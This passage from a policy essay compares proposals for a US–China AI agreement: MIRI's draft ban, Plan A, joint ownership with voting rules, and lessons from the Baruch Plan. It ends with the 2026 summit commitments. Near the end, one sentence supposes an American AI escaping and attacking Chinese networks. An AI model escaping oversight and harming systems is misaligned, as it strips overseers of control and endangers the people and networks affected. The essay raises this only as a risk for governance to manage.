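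Cheating brings a bigger advantage when the legal limit is low and fixed. China could hide about 17,000 chips within the margin that Plan A allows. If those chips matched the H100, they could do in a year at least 200 times the computation that MIRI's limit allows for one training run. Under Plan A the legal models keep improving, and Kokotajlo doubts that a covert project could keep up with them. Legal models would improve much less under MIRI's draft, so a covert project could pull ahead of everyone. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, which would leave a cheat to find better methods alone.

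The two designs disagree most deeply over whether to publish AI research or restrict it. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open research would probably uncover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. This reader wanted to restrict publication and station Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know any such method, and each could use it in secret. Secrecy might delay the discovery, but it wouldn't help the deal survive once the method was found. A Plan A author added that the public needs information to judge whether AI is safe, but accepted that a much longer ban, which the scenario calls Plan S, might be even better than Plan A.

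The Executive Council would have the power to change MIRI's agreement. Scher and colleagues would let other states with significant power or leverage join the council, but want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. A ban also leaves open who will control superintelligence once it is safe to build, so a final sprint to build it remains tempting.

### Owning a project together

In a jointly owned project, the members would vote on what the AI does. Intelsat, a satellite consortium that began in 1964, gave its members stakes based on their use of the satellites. The United States started with 61%, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member's vote on the board at 40%. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, every member state has one vote, however much it pays.

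A share of the votes is not necessarily a binding say. Suppose the leader has 50 votes, the follower has 30, and ten small states have 2 each:

| Votes needed | Smallest groups that can pass a decision |
|---|---|
| 51 | The leader and any one small state |
| 67 | The leader and the follower, or the leader and nine small states |
| 75 | The leader and the follower |
| 85 | The leader, the follower and three small states |

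If a decision needs 51 votes, the leader can ignore the follower as long as the leader has one small ally. If it needs 75, each of the two big powers has a veto, but the small states' votes never make a difference. If it needs 85, any eight small states can block it together, which protects them but makes deadlock more likely. The states can divide income by a different rule. The leader could receive 66% of it, its share in the earlier bargaining example, and still have no more than a veto over decisions.

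A joint project with the right voting rule lets states share control of what a powerful AI does, while MIRI's draft only restrains development. Plan A falls between the two. Each government can keep the ceiling on AI capability from rising, but it cannot control how the other's companies use AI below that ceiling, so each could still use permitted AI against the other.

Neither Intelsat nor CERN involved rivals sharing something this dangerous. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, yet it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. The government hosting a joint AI could also seize the data centre, though splitting the model between members would make seizing it less useful. Members would have to close their own frontier projects too, or the joint project would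 just be another competitor in the race.

### How the order of concessions defeated the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. Its envoy, Bernard Baruch, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

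The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then set up controls, and the great powers would keep their veto. A United Nations commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

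When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over control of atomic weapons, each wanted the other to make the first concession, one that would be hard to reverse. The American proposal would have opened Soviet mines and factories to outsiders while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before finding out whether inspectors could do their work.

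The earlier bargaining example shows how much trust going first can require. A completed deal is worth 0.59 to the leader and 0.31 to the follower, compared with 0.49 and 0.21 from racing. Suppose a party that makes its whole concession first gets nothing if the other backs out. The leader will go first only if it is at least 83% sure that the follower will keep the deal, and the follower only if it is at least 68% sure that the leader will. If they trade concessions in ten equal steps, so that a betrayed party loses only a tenth of what racing would have been worth to it, the thresholds fall to 33% for the leader and 17% for the follower.

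Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin was already building a bomb and may never have accepted real inspections. But the plan's sequencing is still a warning to anyone who wants to revive it, such as Guerreschi, whose coalition is trying to persuade Trump to co-lead a similar treaty for AI. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. The leader would have to move first, but it would give up fairly little. The United States could lift the rules if China refused, and Kokotajlo expects a slower America to slow China as well, because Chinese developers build on American progress.

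### Why China might refuse second place

If the United States and China slowed down equally, China would give up its chance to catch up and would still be behind when the deal ended. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a similar concern heard in Beijing. When the columnist mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had eventually built up nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

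Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious way to do this is to withhold advanced chips. In the bargaining example, if tighter trade restrictions cut the follower's chance of winning from 30% to 10%, the follower would settle for 8% of control instead of 23%, but the leader would demand at least 70% instead of 54%. The threat therefore makes China more willing to sign, but it also makes the United States less willing to offer equal terms. It leads to an equal deal only if the United States already wants one. It could want one if a secure half of control is worth 0.9 to it, on a scale where full control is worth 1, because an equal split would then be worth 0.81 and racing only 0.63.

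The threat may also be weakening. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were scarce because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Pressure meant to restrain China could also push it into racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urges the United States not to provoke it.

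China may not believe it is losing. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on Plan A, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months but notes that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. It argues that such a confident country is unlikely to accept one of the most invasive deals in history.

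One of Plan A's authors replied that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested in one if China caught up. This argument holds only if the two countries agree about who is behind. If each expects to win, there may be no division of control that satisfies both, as with the overconfident developers in the earlier example.

### Objections to sharing power

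Many Americans would object to giving an authoritarian government any say over powerful AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but think the present course creates more. Kokotajlo points out that winning the race might also end American democracy, since superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, could help a president become a dictator.

That reply is convincing against a secret national project, and less so against one that courts and Congress can supervise. The objection is also stronger for some designs than for others. MIRI's draft gives Beijing no new powerful AI. A veto in a joint project would let China stop the AI from acting but not order it to act. Plan A helps Chinese companies reach the frontier, and their government could use the resulting AI for repression.

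Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each power's data centres are within the other's reach. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats the host countries as convenient geography instead of sovereign actors. *Introducing Plan A* describes other countries as observers who don't really vote, and says that including them isn't strictly necessary. They would get data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth it creates, but without a vote they could not stop the two powers from reducing those benefits later. Only the few states with leverage over the chip supply could demand a vote before the deal begins.

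A body strong enough to police all AI could itself become a danger. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A would let governments monitor nearly everything people do with AI, at a time when most business and politics would depend on it. At most 100,000 H100-equivalent chips out of a possible 100 billion, or one in a million, would come with a guarantee that nobody stores users' conversations. Another 100 million chips would have a weaker guarantee. A Plan A author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, which leave frontier AI in fewer hands. Another participant answered that governments able to carry out the plan could drop its privacy rules. Neither power would have much reason to stop the other from spying on its own citizens, so the privacy rules would need the backing of courts or elections.

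The essay also criticises the lack of a procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic doubts that either state would leave its data centres vulnerable to the other without a better procedure. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Friedman adds that with data centres this exposed, a country might be tempted to strike first during a false alarm.

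Plan A invites better ideas and says that even a loose arrangement improves on the present. That may be true once the arrangement exists, but the lack of a way to break ties makes it harder to get governments to sign. Two members cannot outvote each other, and neither is likely to trust a third party with the deciding vote.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The written commitments from Xi's visit to Washington in September are in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (The Trump administration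 calls all AI "super intelligence.") Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The leaders went further in their remarks. According to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), Xi said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should keep it under human control. Trump stressed the importance of dialogue. Earlier that month he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

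The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and their understanding on AI from that meeting is known through remarks by Bessent. He said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In an interview that Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described this as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" operations at another. He counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements and said that competition over AI between the two countries would not affect it.

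Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, and *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) starts from that agreement. The new understanding is broader, but it limits how armed forces use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Both countries could keep to it and still race to superintelligence, and Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

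The reported commitments don't cover the location of chips, a limit on training or inspections, all of which Plan A and MIRI's draft need, or a vote over anyone's AI, which a joint project needs. The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But a government secretly speeding up its AI development would not report itself, so the channel would do little to shorten the detection lag.

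In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose modest talks in which technical experts and senior officials exchange good practice for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating over export controls. Such talks are much easier to hold, but they would not address the pace of development and would give up the leverage that Goldstein and Salib want to use. Kokotajlo imagines cooperation more like the American and Soviet war effort against Germany, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact.

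As a small step, both governments could declare their largest data centres to each other. Satellites can already find most sites of that size, so neither side would reveal much, and each could check the other's list before offering anything more.
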